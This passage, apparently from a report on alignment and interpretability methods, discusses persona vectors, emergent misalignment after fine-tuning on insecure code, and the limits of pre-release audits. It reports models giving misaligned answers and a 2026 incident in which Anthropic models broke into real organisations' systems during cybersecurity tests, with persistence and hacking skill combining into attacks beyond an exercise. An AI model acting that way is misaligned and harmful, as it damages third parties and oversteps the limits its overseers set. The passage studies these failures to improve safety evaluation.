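Behaviour outside the tested cases is a problem for both approaches. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, the model trained on insecure code with a persona vector gave misaligned answers to only 0.08% of general questions, the same as before fine-tuning, but to 51% of coding questions. The researchers wanted the model to keep its ability to write insecure code, so the method had not failed. However, an auditor who checked only for a general tendency towards evil would have approved the model despite its unsafe code.

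A more serious case came in 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says in its assessment of the incidents that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a security exercise with a faulty set-up that has no permitted solution. The new tests may catch a repeat of the problem, but Anthropic designed them after learning what to look for.

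The exercise also illustrates how harmless traits can combine into something harmful. Developers want a model to be good at finding security flaws and to persist when a task is difficult. Neither trait would look dangerous in a list of the model's features, but together they could lead the model to attack a system outside the exercise if it can't solve the exercise within the rules. Nanda made the general point, in a reply to Cammarata, that knowing what individual neurons do leaves out such combinations. The methods in this section mostly adjust one trait or behaviour at a time, so they have the same limitation.

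Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 critique that models are too complex to explain from their smallest parts upwards, and that researchers should study higher-level representations instead. Persona vectors and probes fit that advice fairly well, because they capture a trait or judgement as a pattern in the activations, and developers can use them without knowing which neurons produce that pattern. This makes them practical but also means they reveal little about the rest of the model.

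Nanda's case for pragmatic work supports a similar conclusion. He argues that researchers should choose a safety problem, compare their method with the simplest alternative and drop the method if it loses, as his team at Google DeepMind did when ordinary probes outperformed sparse autoencoders. The results in this section can support comparisons between methods on specific problems. For example, reward shaping restored refusals when inoculation prompting did not, and persona vectors prevented emergent misalignment only slightly better than carefully chosen data. These comparisons can help a developer decide how to train a model, but they don't establish that the model is safe, because it may still fail in ways that nobody thought to measure.
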